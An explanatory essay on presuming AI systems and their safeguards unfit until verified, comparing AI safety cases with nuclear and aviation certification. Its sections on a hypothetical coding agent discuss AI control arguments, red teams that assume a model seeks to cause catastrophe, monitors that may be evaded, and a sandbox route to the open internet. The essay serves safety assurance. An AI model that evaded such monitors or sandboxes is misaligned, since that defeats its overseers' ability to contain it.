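# Should AI Systems Be Presumed Unfit for Use Until Their Safeguards and Evaluations Are Verified?

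## What does it mean to presume a safety system unfit until it is verified?

A presumption of unfitness is a rule that treats a system as unsafe until someone shows that it is safe. Regulators of nuclear power and civil aviation apply such rules to whole plants and aircraft, and to the individual parts that protect them. Researchers and developers have recently begun to borrow some of this practice for artificial intelligence. They would apply it to models, and it could also cover the software that contains, monitors and tests them.

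Suppose a company wants to run a coding agent, an AI system that writes and executes software with little supervision. The agent will work in the company's code repositories, where it can install packages and run commands. It runs inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it from reaching other machines. A second AI model, the monitor, reads the agent's commands and blocks those that look dangerous. The agent also behaved well in the vendor's evaluations, which test what it can do and what it tends to do. No independent party has tested the sandbox, the monitor or the evaluations.

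This company is not unusual. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025. They found a documented sandbox for nine of them, no published internal safety results for 25, and no information about third-party testing for 23. They did not test the agents themselves, so the counts measure disclosure, and a vendor may have tested a good deal without publishing any of it.

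Under a presumption of fitness, the company switches the agent on and leaves it on until somebody finds a hole in the sandbox or something the monitor missed. Under a presumption of unfitness, the company keeps the agent off, or somewhere it can do little damage, until somebody has shown that the protections work. The vendor's failure to provide evidence therefore counts against it only under the second presumption. The choice of presumption hardly matters when the evidence is strong. If testers broke out of the sandbox in an afternoon, for example, the company should keep the agent off under either one. The choice matters only when the evidence is thin, missing or disputed, as it is for this company.

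A presumption determines what happens when nobody has shown the matter either way, so it is compatible with almost any belief about the facts. A court that presumes a defendant innocent takes no view on how many defendants are guilty. Similarly, an engineer may think it quite likely that a sandbox will contain an AI system and still have to treat the sandbox as unproven.

### The four parts of a presumption

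"Unsafe until shown otherwise" can be applied only once someone has decided who must produce the evidence, how strong it must be, who judges it, and what nobody may do in the meantime. British nuclear law specifies all four. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), restates them. The "dutyholder", normally the company that holds the site licence, must demonstrate that it understands and controls the hazards to the standard the law requires, which includes reducing risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". ONR's inspectors judge whether the demonstration is adequate. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a nuclear installation of the kinds the Act covers without a licence from ONR. The 2026 text is a consultation draft, but the legal duties behind it are old.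 ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date of the final version.

A rule can specify some of these parts and leave others open. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) discuss an arrangement in which AI developers must submit their safety arguments to a regulator that has no formal power to restrict deployment. This puts the burden of producing evidence on the developer but does not prohibit any deployment. They also describe self-regulation, where one team inside a company writes the argument, another reviews it and the leadership decides. Such a company could set itself a demanding standard, but it would also decide whether it had met that standard.

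How strong the evidence must be is equally unsettled. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable ceiling on the probability that AI systems cause a catastrophe during a "deployment window", the limited period for which an approval holds. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues treats a yearly probability of one in ten million or more as unacceptable for an event that kills at least a thousand people. If the deployment window lasted a year, the two ceilings would differ by a factor of 10,000, for harms of broadly similar size. Both figures are illustrations, not proposals for law. Still, people who agree on the default could disagree widely about the evidence needed to overcome it.

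The rule is seldom a total ban while verification is pending. In *Safety cases*, its guide for inspectors, the regulator ONR expects an adequate safety case before a project moves to its next stage, for example from design to construction. Engineers can therefore design a plant before they are allowed to build it. The company with the coding agent needs a similar arrangement, because the agent has to run somewhere to be tested. "Unfit" therefore has to mean unfit for a particular use. An agent may be unfit for the company's live network but fit for an isolated machine with nothing of value on it.

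### What there is to verify

A safety function is a task that a system must perform to prevent or limit harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary gives the standard examples for a nuclear power plant: shutting the reactor down and keeping it shut down, removing the leftover heat, and limiting radioactive releases. For the coding agent, the safety functions might be to keep the agent's programs away from other machines and to stop a destructive command before it runs. More than one piece of equipment may be able to perform the same function.

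A supporting component is any part that a safety claim depends on. This includes the sandbox, the monitor and whatever they need to work. ONR's *Glossary of terms* has a related category, "essential services", for the electricity, water, compressed air and other resources that keep safety measures in working order. The monitor's equivalents would be the feed of commands it reads, the server it runs on and the engineer who answers its alarms. Evaluations are also supporting components, although they don't block anything. If the company claims that the monitor catches nine dangerous commands in ten, that figure came from a test, and a fault in the test software would leave the claim without support.

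Verification means showing, by test, analysis or inspection, that a component does what its specification says. The methods the IAEA lists include repeating a calculation in a different way, comparing a new design with a similar proven one, running tests and demonstrations, and reviewing documents. Validation means showing that the specification itself is right for the intended use. Suppose the sandbox's specification allows the agent to contact only one server, from which it downloads software packages. Engineers verify the sandbox by trying every other route and finding them all closed. Then someone notices that the package server will also forward requests to the open internet. The sandbox meets its specification, but the specification fails validation because it lets the agent get out.

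The same problem is harder for the monitor. Its specification might require it to flag 95% of the dangerous commands in a test collection, which is easy to measure. Validating the monitor requires checking whether that collection resembles what this agent would do on this company's systems, and a high score does not show that it does.

The monitor and the agent play opposite roles, but rules about them are easy to confuse because both are AI models, perhaps from the same family. Evidence that the agent is weak counts in its favour because the agent could cause harm, whereas a weak monitor is dangerous because it may fail to prevent that harm. A distinction from nuclear engineering helps with less clear cases. In ONR's usage, a "safety system" performs only safety functions, while a "safety-related" system does ordinary operational work that also has a safety benefit. The monitor resembles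 a safety system. An agent that developers have trained to refuse destructive commands looks more like a safety-related system, since the same model does the work and provides part of the protection.

For this reason, the default may need to differ between the agent and the monitor. A company that keeps an unverified agent switched off loses the agent's work but removes the hazard. Applying the presumption of unfitness just as literally to the monitor would make the company less safe if the agent runs anyway, because it would remove a protection that might have worked. It makes better sense to let the company run the unverified monitor but forbid the company to rely on it.

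### Using a safeguard and giving it credit

Engineers give a safeguard "credit" when they treat it as working in a calculation or argument that a system is safe. A safeguard can be present, switched on and useful without receiving credit.

To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose that the agent attempts something seriously harmful ten times a year, that the sandbox fails to contain one in 100 of these attempts, and that the monitor misses one in 10. Harm occurs only when both fail.

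| Safeguards that receive credit | Calculation | Expected harmful events |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and monitor | 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year | One in a hundred years |
| Sandbox only | 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year | One in ten years |
| Neither | 10 a year | Ten every year |

If the company has set a limit of one event in fifty years, it meets that limit when it takes credit for both safeguards but not when it takes credit for the sandbox alone. The monitor works the same way in both cases, but crediting it changes what the company may claim and therefore whether it may run the agent.

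The figure in the first row also holds only if the sandbox and the monitor fail independently. If one misconfigured server took the monitor down every time it opened the sandbox, the company would be back at one event in ten years, however well the monitor did in its own tests. Engineers call a fault that disables several safeguards at once a common-cause failure. Because of such faults, verifying two safeguards separately may not justify giving them credit as a pair.

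The last row corresponds to what ONR calls "unmitigated consequences", the consequences of a fault if every safety measure is absent or fails. The calculation includes only passive features, such as walls and pipes, that the fault does not affect. An analyst can then see how much of the claimed safety depends on each safeguard, and so how much evidence each one needs.

Clymer and colleagues draw the same distinction for AI in different terms. In an "inability argument", the claim is that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, so the argument does not rely on safeguards. In a "control argument", the claim is that the system could not cause a catastrophe given the safeguards around it, so the argument depends on how good those safeguards are. They compare the first to arguing that a robber will not steal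 a diamond because the robber is an infant, and the second to arguing that the robber will not steal it because he is in jail.

The second kind of credit is hard to earn in their scheme. A control argument starts from the assumption that some models and users will follow their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. A red team, a group that tests safeguards by trying to defeat them, must look for those strategies and show that the safeguards stop them. Catching honest mistakes for a year would not earn a monitor any credit against an agent or user trying to evade it.

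### The safety case

A developer sets all this out in a safety case. Buhl and colleagues define a safety case as an argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets the objective of being safe enough within a stated scope. They also say that the case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly otherwise.

- **Objective.** This must concern outcomes. "The agent will cause no more than one serious breach in fifty years" is an objective, and "we tested the agent with the latest methods" is not.
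- **Argument.** The developer has to explain why the evidence is relevant and sufficient. A folder of test results does not make a safety case, however thick it is.
- **Evidence.** Test results go here, along with expert judgements, mathematical models, proofs and records of procedures. Reviewers should check some of it for themselves, for instance by repeating selected evaluations.
- **Scope.** The case holds for one system in one setting, with its safeguards in place. Buhl and colleagues give an example in which an AI assistant watches users' activity and reports suspected violations to staff, and in which the developer must write a new case once the system's capabilities have grown past a stated margin.

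Scope will probably be the first element to cause problems for the company with the agent. A safety case for an agent that is allowed to read one repository provides little evidence that the same agent is safe a month later, after someone has given it the passwords to the live servers.

Safety cases come from British nuclear regulation. The industry adopted them in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). The change was part of a move away from checking compliance with fixed rules. The regulator would set goals, and the operator, who knew the plant best, would have to argue that the plant met them. Other British industries adopted safety cases after disasters such as the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, in offshore oil, and the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, in high-rise housing. The practice spread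 largely because it seemed sensible, and critics still point to the lack of robust evidence that it works.

Clymer and colleagues brought safety cases to advanced AI in March 2024, with a framework in which developers write the case and separate evaluators assess it. Buhl and colleagues followed in October with an account of how companies and governments might use safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), much of the later usage derives from these two papers, including the definitions in the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities. A nuclear safety case begins with the design and continues until the plant is dismantled, and ONR wants it to show how the operator will control each hazard before the risk exists. Feakins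 and colleagues complain that AI safety cases instead focus mainly on the decision to deploy a finished model.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability arguments first and on control arguments later, as their systems grew more powerful. Buhl and colleagues agreed that inability arguments would not last, and warned in 2024 that the alternatives lacked well-established methods. The company with the coding agent can hardly argue that its agent is unable to do damage, because the agent installs software and runs commands on the company's network. Its case has to rely on the sandbox, the monitor or the agent's own good behaviour, and the company has no independent test of any of them.

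## What must be shown before a nuclear safety system is licensed?

Around 1990 two nuclear operators, one in Canada and one in Britain, wanted to rely on software to shut down their reactors in an emergency. Their safeguards, like those of the company with the coding agent, were hard to prove reliable, but unlike that company, each operator needed a regulator's approval before it could run its plant. Most of the argument in both countries was about what evidence would be adequate for software, because nobody had settled that question.

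### Darlington

The Darlington station, east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two independent shutdown systems. The first drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core. The second injects a solution of gadolinium nitrate, which also absorbs neutrons. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) reports that these shutdown systems were the first safety systems in a Canadian nuclear plant to run on software. The programs had only about 20,000 lines of FORTRAN and Pascal and 6,000 of assembler, many of them comments.

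*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) is the main source for the history of the dispute and draws on interviews with people on all sides. In 1982 the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, told the utility, Ontario Hydro, that it had no objection in principle to computer-based shutdown systems. A 1985 audit found that the developers were not always following their own plan and had started coding before they issued the specification. By 1987 the regulator was warning that the software could delay the licence.

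The developers had tested the software extensively. But the specification mixed English with informal program text, and reviewers could not establish from the documents whether the code did everything the specification required and nothing else.

The regulator hired David Parnas, a computer scientist, who recommended restructuring the program. Ontario Hydro refused, on the grounds that the code had a good history and that a rewrite could introduce new errors. Going back to a hardware system would have taken a year, just to obtain the equipment. In January 1989 Parnas proposed a way out, which was to inspect the existing code mathematically. Wassyng and colleagues describe the procedure:

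1. The utility and the reactor's developer wrote the required behaviour of each shutdown system as a set of mathematical tables.
2. A team of analysts worked backwards from the code. For each subprogram they produced a table that gave its outputs directly in terms of its inputs.
3. Another team compared the two sets of tables and investigated every difference.
4. The regulator's representatives went through the results with the utility, in a meeting that an independent consultant moderated.

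Suppose the requirement is to shut down when pressure exceeds 100 units, but the code shuts down at 100 or above. The tables differ at exactly 100, and an analyst has to decide whether that matters.

Asmis, who had headed the division that assessed the software, explains in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software* why the regulator wanted this on top of testing. When engineers test a reactor's containment building at 1.15 times its design pressure, they can trust it at all lower pressures. Software has no such continuity, so passing tests at two neighbouring inputs does not guarantee that it will work for the inputs between them. Installing a second copy of the program does not help either, because the copy contains the same error, and even separate teams writing their own versions tend to make related mistakes.

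Craigen and colleagues put the inspection at about 35 person-years. The shutdown computers cost about C$16 million including hardware, and a quarter of that went on verification. The delay cost much more, between C$40 million and C$240 million, because it lasted at least two or three months and perhaps as long as a year, with interest at C$20 million a month. Parnas pointed out that vibration and bearing problems were also holding up the station. In *Parnas Tables*, Kelly, a retired utility engineer who took part, gives a much higher figure for the verification, more than $18 million. His figure is rough, since it appears to come from multiplying 60 people by 60 hours a week, 52 weeks and $100 an hour, but it is still well below the lowest estimate of the interest.

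The participants disagree about what the inspection achieved. Ontario Hydro and the developer told Craigen and colleagues that nobody had found a safety-related problem, and that they had needed the formal work only to get the licence. Parnas said the inspection had exposed a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed, and that an ambiguous document had caused it. Kelly writes that the money brought "no increase in safety". Craigen and colleagues conclude that the inspection uncovered discrepancies and that in a few instances, where safety was an issue, the developers changed the code. If so, the inspection made the software safer, though probably not by much for the price.

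Kelly also complains that the inspectors ignored the compiler, the software that translates the program into machine instructions. Asmis says the regulator did this deliberately because the translation tools had been reliable in service. The regulator relied on testing to check them and concentrated the inspection on the handwritten code.

When the regulator licensed Ontario Hydro for full power in February 1990, it said the software was acceptable only for the time being and had to be redesigned. Until it was replaced, the utility could not change the software, because assessing a change would have meant repeating the whole verification. For the replacement, engineers wrote the requirements and the design as tables from the start and verified each stage against the one before. The regulator's staff closely examined one slice of the finished system, which the developers could not predict,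 and no longer reviewed everything.

The developers began writing the original software in 1983, but the two sides agreed on how to inspect it only in May 1989. Much of the expense seems to come from that six-year gap. The case is therefore good evidence that a presumption of unfitness can be ruinously expensive if the regulator and the applicant settle the standard of proof after the product is finished, but it does little to show that such expense is unavoidable.

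### Sizewell B

Sizewell B is Britain's only pressurised-water reactor. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1989), the record of the UK Parliament, the reactor's designers planned a computer-based primary protection system for all faults and a secondary system without computers for the more likely ones.

The primary system's software was about 100,000 lines long. In an open letter reported by The Independent, a task force of the British Computer Society, a professional body, called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program that long. It saw gaps in the demonstration and suggested upgrading the secondary system.

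The inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, treated the software as unfit until the operator had proved otherwise. A minister told Parliament in October 1991 that the inspectorate would not consent to its operation until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records that the inspectorate wanted a "robust demonstration" of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from the prototype onwards, and the inspectorate published these requirements. The independent work included analysis with MALPAS, a tool that examines a program's text without running it. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* mentions this analysis as a precedent for a newer station.

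The operator never had to show that the software alone was reliable enough for the reactor. The requirement for the protection as a whole was no more than one failure in ten million demands, where a "demand" is an occasion on which the system has to act. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, gives the typical division:

0.001 (primary, with computers) × 0.0001 (secondary, without) = 0.0000001

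The software could therefore fail at most once in a thousand demands. Multiplying the two failure probabilities assumes that the systems fail independently, and the operator could argue that they would because the secondary system was simple hardware. At Darlington, both shutdown systems ran on software, although different teams had built them on different machines.

In late 1992 the operator was planning to load fuel in 1994, and the reactor first supplied electricity in February 1995, so the software is unlikely to have caused a long delay. The reactor is still running, but that does not prove the software met its target, since a protection system may face few serious demands in thirty years.

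### The two-part demand

British inspectors still ask for much the same things as in 1991, now under principle ESS.27 of ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, which the guide on computer-based systems quotes and explains. When safety depends significantly on software, the operator must supply two bodies of evidence, called production excellence and independent confidence-building.

Production excellence means that the system's makers did good work at every step, from the first specification to the installed equipment. They must follow current standards, run a quality management system and test every function. People who wrote neither the specification nor the design must check the system before it goes to the site. After installation, someone who did not help specify, design or make it must devise a demonstration that it works with the plant.

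In independent confidence-building, a team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished product. The team analyses the code, reviews how the supplier worked and assesses the supplier's tests, preferably with methods the supplier did not use. It normally starts only after the supplier has finished its own checks, because otherwise it might examine a version that is never installed in the plant.

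Strength in one part can reduce what ONR asks for in the other, but both have to be sound. A good process can still produce a faulty program, and outsiders who look only at the finished program will miss things. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, that casts doubt on the production process, so the operator must correct them, go back through the process to look for similar errors, and repeat enough of the independent work to show that the corrected system is adequate. An operator may compensate for a weakness in production with extra analysis aimed at it, but may not also count that analysis as independent confidence-building.

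The developer of the new Hinkley Point C station described an early round of tests on its protection system as "debugging" and made no safety claim based on the results. ONR's *Inspection of factory acceptance testing of the protection system* (2021) records the inspector's reply that the company still had to follow its procedures properly, because the results would inform the next version of the design and so affected the case for production excellence. An independent assessment of the protection system is also mandatory before anyone loads fuel, Power Technology reports.

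### How much reliability an operator may claim

A system that fails to meet the two-part requirement still gets some credit. Under ONR's guide, an operator can generally claim no better than about three failures in ten demands for a computer-based system, unless it can robustly justify a better figure. An analyst may therefore assume that an unproven system works about seven times in ten. This default allows partial credit, whereas the coding agent's monitor seemed to be eligible only for full credit or none.

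ONR also tells its inspectors to watch for operators who combine small reliability claims for many systems. If failures were independent, two systems that each fail on 30% of demands would both fail on 9%, and three would all fail on 2.7%. ONR's guide says operators should claim a combined failure rate no lower than about 10% for the low-integrity systems in one fault sequence, because of the risk of a common-cause failure in their software.

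With current techniques, an operator can justifiably claim no better than one failure in 10,000 demands for any single computer-based safety system. An operator who needs better protection against a large release of radioactive material should normally add a simple hardware system, as at Sizewell B. Despite considerable research, ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems fail independently. It may accept such a pair as a special case after a detailed analysis.

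### What a run of successful tests can show

Testing gives a more exact reason for modest claims. Suppose that a shutdown system fails on each demand with probability p. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the true failure probability were p or worse, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers choose a small number, a, as the highest chance they will accept of being misled in this way, and then solve for n:

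(1 − p)ⁿ = a

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(a)

n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

For one failure in 10,000 at 99% confidence, p is 0.0001 and a is 0.01. The result is −4.60517 / −0.000100005, or about 46,050 tests without a failure, which agrees with the figure of roughly 46,000 in ONR's guide. Here, "99% confidence" means that a system that fails more often than once in 10,000 demands would pass all the tests at most 1% of the time. The probability that the system is good enough may not be 99%, because it also depends on how likely the system was to be good enough before testing.

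When p is small, n is close to 4.6/p, so showing that p is ten times smaller takes ten times as many tests. The table applies the formula to ONR's limits, with an invented pace of one test a minute. Class 1 systems are the most important to safety and class 3 the least.

| Claim | Failures per demand | Tests without failure (99% confidence) | Time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| General limit without a robust justification | 3 in 10 | 13 | 13 minutes |
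| Limit for class 3 | 1 in 100 | 459 | 8 hours |
| Limit for class 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 3 days |
| Limit for class 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 32 days |
| All protection at Sizewell B | 1 in 10 million | 46 million | 88 years |

The secondary system at Sizewell B therefore greatly reduced the testing needed, at least on paper. A single computer-based system would have needed 46 million failure-free tests to support the overall target, while the share of that target assigned to the software corresponds to 4,603. ONR also lets analysts work at a lower confidence level of 50% when they want a best estimate for a model of the whole plant's risk. At that level, a claim of one in 10,000 takes only about 7,000 tests.

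All these figures depend on assumptions that are easy to state and hard to satisfy:

- **The tests are representative.** Engineers must draw them at random from the situations that the system will meet, in proportion to how often each occurs. If they get the mix wrong, they measure the wrong failure rate. The calculation also has no room for an attacker, who would look for the inputs that cause failure.
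- **The tests are independent.** The system has to be in the same state at the start of each one. Otherwise a fault that develops slowly may never appear.
- **Somebody can recognise a failure.** This takes a trustworthy source of correct answers. At Darlington, Parnas asked to see some results from tests on site and found a discrepancy. The staff were checking the results by hand and were months behind.
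- **The system stays the same.** If test 40,000 reveals a fault, the engineers have to correct it and retest the new version, and the earlier tests no longer support the claim in the same way.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that testing alone can support only fairly modest claims, and that adding other evidence, such as a good development process or a mathematical proof, is still not enough to show that a system meets the most extreme targets. In one of their results, an engineer begins with no idea of the failure probability and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n successes, the chance of m more without a failure is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For large n, this is almost exactly one half when m equals n, so a system that has just passed 46,050 tests has only about an even chance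 of passing another 46,050.

That starting assumption is pessimistic for a system that competent people built with care, and the two-part demand exists partly to justify a less pessimistic one. ONR tells inspectors in its guide to rely mainly on engineering evidence about the software and to treat statistical tests as support, and it does not try to turn all of the evidence into a number.

### Parts that nobody made for nuclear use

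The software at Darlington and Sizewell B was written for reactors. Plants also use relays, valves and digital controllers from manufacturers with no nuclear quality programme. In the United States, such a part is initially unacceptable for a safety function, but it can become acceptable through commercial-grade dedication, a process defined in the federal regulation 10 CFR Part 21.

The buyer, or a specialist firm, first identifies the part's "critical characteristics", the properties that, once verified, give reasonable assurance that the part will perform its safety function. For a relay, these might include its switching voltage, its switching speed and whether it still works during an earthquake. The buyer verifies them by inspection, test or analysis after delivery. Where this is not enough, the buyer can also examine the manufacturer's controls, watch the part being made or study its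 record in service. This work must follow the nuclear quality rules. A part that passes has the same standing as one made under a nuclear quality programme, and whoever dedicated it becomes responsible for evaluating and reporting defects.

The procedure works better for a relay than for a digital controller, because measurements on a finished controller reveal little about faults in its software. American guidance for digital equipment therefore adds "dependability" to the characteristics the buyer must verify. To verify it, the buyer asks how the manufacturer developed the software and controls changes to it.

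British operators face the same difficulty with "smart" devices, such as sensors that contain software. ONR applies a version of the two-part demand to these devices, which operators can meet only if the manufacturer cooperates. An operator that cannot get the source code must show that it made reasonable efforts and that no practicable alternative exists. For the least demanding uses, ONR may accept an independent test house's published findings as evidence of good production, if the operator has checked that they apply to its own use. The company with the coding agent is in a similar position, since the vendor holds much of the evidence it needs.

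### AI in nuclear safety functions

In September 2024, ONR, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (successor to the regulator in the Darlington case) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a paper setting out non-binding principles. The regulators propose to judge a use of AI by how serious the consequences of a failure would be and how much the AI may do without a person. They want developers to begin with established nuclear safety and security engineering, consider the people who will work with the system, and manage the AI throughout its life.

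ONR's existing expectations for computer-based systems would also apply to a neural network in a British reactor's protection system, and they would be difficult to meet. ONR wants safety systems to avoid complexity. For class 1 systems it expects analysis of the source code, but a neural network's behaviour depends largely on numbers learned from data, so reading the code explains little. Retraining would produce a new version, and some of the earlier testing might no longer count. Without a robust justification, the operator could claim a failure rate no better than about three in ten demands. The most plausible early role for a neural network is probably as an addition to a conventional protection system that is already adequate on its own.

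ONR's principles do allow an operator to claim more. When a system has no reliability data, they call for a case-by-case analysis that includes a full examination of the scientific issues, a review of comparable precedents, an independent assessment if the system is complex, and periodic review as knowledge improves. The first operator to propose a neural network for shutting down a reactor would have very few comparable precedents to include in that review.

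## What must be shown before an aircraft function is certified?

An aircraft can't be shut down in flight the way a reactor can, so if a computer malfunctions at cruising altitude, the crew has to keep flying with whatever still works. Aviation authorities therefore demand a great deal of evidence before an aircraft carries passengers. The manufacturer of a new airliner, known as the applicant, needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU, which requires showing that the design complies with the regulations.

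The main American rule for the systems on board a large aircraft is section 25.1309 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and EASA has a very similar one. Under both, the worse the consequences of a function failing, the rarer the failure has to be and the more carefully the applicant has to develop the function's equipment and software.

### From a possible failure to a target

Thrust reversers direct an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. In 1991 a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 that was climbing over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. For the software that controls a reverser, the chain of reasoning runs roughly as follows:

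1. The applicant lists the ways in which the function can fail. The reverser may not deploy on the runway, it may deploy in the air, or the cockpit may show the wrong position.
2. The applicant ranks each failure by its effect on the aircraft, the crew and the passengers. A reverser that stays shut on a long, dry runway is a nuisance, but one that opens in flight can destroy the aircraft.
3. Each rank brings a probability target and a level of rigour for development. The worst failure to which the software could contribute normally sets its level.
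4. Engineers propose a design and analyse whether it could meet the targets.
5. They repeat the analysis on the finished design, with test results, and the authority decides whether to accept it.

The industry guideline for this process is ARP4754B, from the standards body SAE International, and a companion, ARP4761, covers the safety analysis. Neither is law, but regulators accept ARP4761 as a way to comply with it, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. The FAA's guidance on the rule gives these targets:

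| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to be relied on | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
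| Minor | Slightly smaller margins or slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No target | E |

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation that the FAA's guidance sets out. Historically, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. The authorities then assumed that an airliner has about 100 potential catastrophic failures:

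0.000001 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001

According to the guidance, the number 100 is arbitrary. A separate requirement is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is.

Suppose, for example, that the reverser can open in flight only if a control valve and an independent lock both fail, and that each fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, a tenth of what the target allows. But suppose the lock can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics inspect it only every 1,000 hours. When the valve fails, an average of 500 hours will have passed since the last inspection, so the chance that the lock is already broken is about 500 × 0.00001 = 0.005. The reverser would then open about once in 20 million hours, 50 times as often as the target allows. Since 2024 the American rule has set separate limits on such hidden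 failures.

The later requirements depend on how severe the applicant ranks each failure. If the applicant ranks a failure too low, as Boeing did with the automatic trim software of the 737 MAX, the engineers can meet every later requirement and still build something dangerous.

### From a target to a way of working

Engineers can measure failure rates for the valve and the lock because parts wear out. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, which are in every copy from the day of delivery. For software, the applicant therefore follows DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011. It sets objectives for planning, requirements, design, coding, testing and control of changes.

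| Level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Every statement, every decision, and the separate effect of each condition in a decision |
| B | 69 | 18 | Every statement and every decision |
| C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | No coverage of the code required |
| E | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

An independent check means that an item is verified by someone other than its author, or in some cases by a tool. The checker may work for the same company as the author. This requirement is weaker than independent confidence-building in British nuclear regulation, where the people who examine the software have no ties to its supplier.

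To illustrate the last column, suppose a program opens the reverser if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. A single test in which both are true can execute every statement. Covering every decision takes a second test, in which the reverser stays shut. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: both true, only the lever pulled, and only the aircraft on the ground. The test with only the lever pulled shows whether the software keeps the reverser shut if a pilot pulls the lever by mistake in flight. An applicant at level B could satisfy the coverage rule without that test, though good requirements would lead to it anyway.

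Engineers derive tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests execute. Code that no test executes may indicate a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers must trace the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it meets each one.

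The applicant can sometimes lower the required assurance level by changing the architecture. Under ARP4754B, two sufficiently independent items at level B may together protect against a catastrophic failure, where a single item would need level A. The applicant has to justify the claim that the items are independent, which includes addressing the possibility that both development teams misread the same requirement.

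### Why testing alone cannot show one in a billion

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, examined whether anyone could measure such a low failure rate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The calculation resembles the one for nuclear shutdown systems, with hours in place of demands. If software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, it survives T hours with probability e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, the engineers want software at the target rate to have only a 5% chance of surviving the test:

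e^(−λT) = 0.05

T = ln(20) / λ = 2.996 / 0.000000001, or about 3 billion hours

One computer running day and night would take about 340,000 years to complete the roughly 3 billion hours of testing. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years, and a single failure would spoil the result. The overall target for Sizewell B implied far less testing, at 88 years.

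Butler and Finelli also considered ways around the problem. One was to measure how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix errors, then extrapolate. They found that reaching the lowest failure rates would still take far too much testing.

Another was to have separate teams write several versions of the program. If two versions each failed independently once in 100,000 hours, they would fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. Testing each version would take only about 300,000 hours, or about four months on a hundred computers. But almost all of the claimed reliability would come from the assumption of independence. To check that assumption, engineers would have to measure how often both versions fail together, which is as rare as the failure they could not measure to begin with. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), with 27 versions of one program, had already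 found that versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

### What the development process is supposed to supply

Regulators let the applicant calculate failure probabilities for hardware only, and treat software as acceptable if it was developed to the right level. In the analysis of the reverser, the valve has a failure rate of one in 100,000, while the program has only a development level, designated by a letter. DO-178C states that a level does not imply any failure rate, and that analysts cannot use it as they would use a hardware failure rate.

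The table of objectives shows only a loose connection between what each level requires and its target failure rate. Moving from level B to level A adds two objectives, 12 independent checks and a stricter rule for tests, while the target failure rate becomes a hundred times lower. Nobody has shown that those additions make software a hundred times less likely to fail, or even ten times. The levels reflect what experts have agreed is a reasonable amount of effort for a given hazard.

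Defenders can point to aviation's good record. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, argued in *New Challenges in Certification for Aircraft Software* (2011) that the approach seems to work, although nobody fully understands why. When the technology changes, a developer who does not know which activities produced that record cannot tell which are safe to drop.

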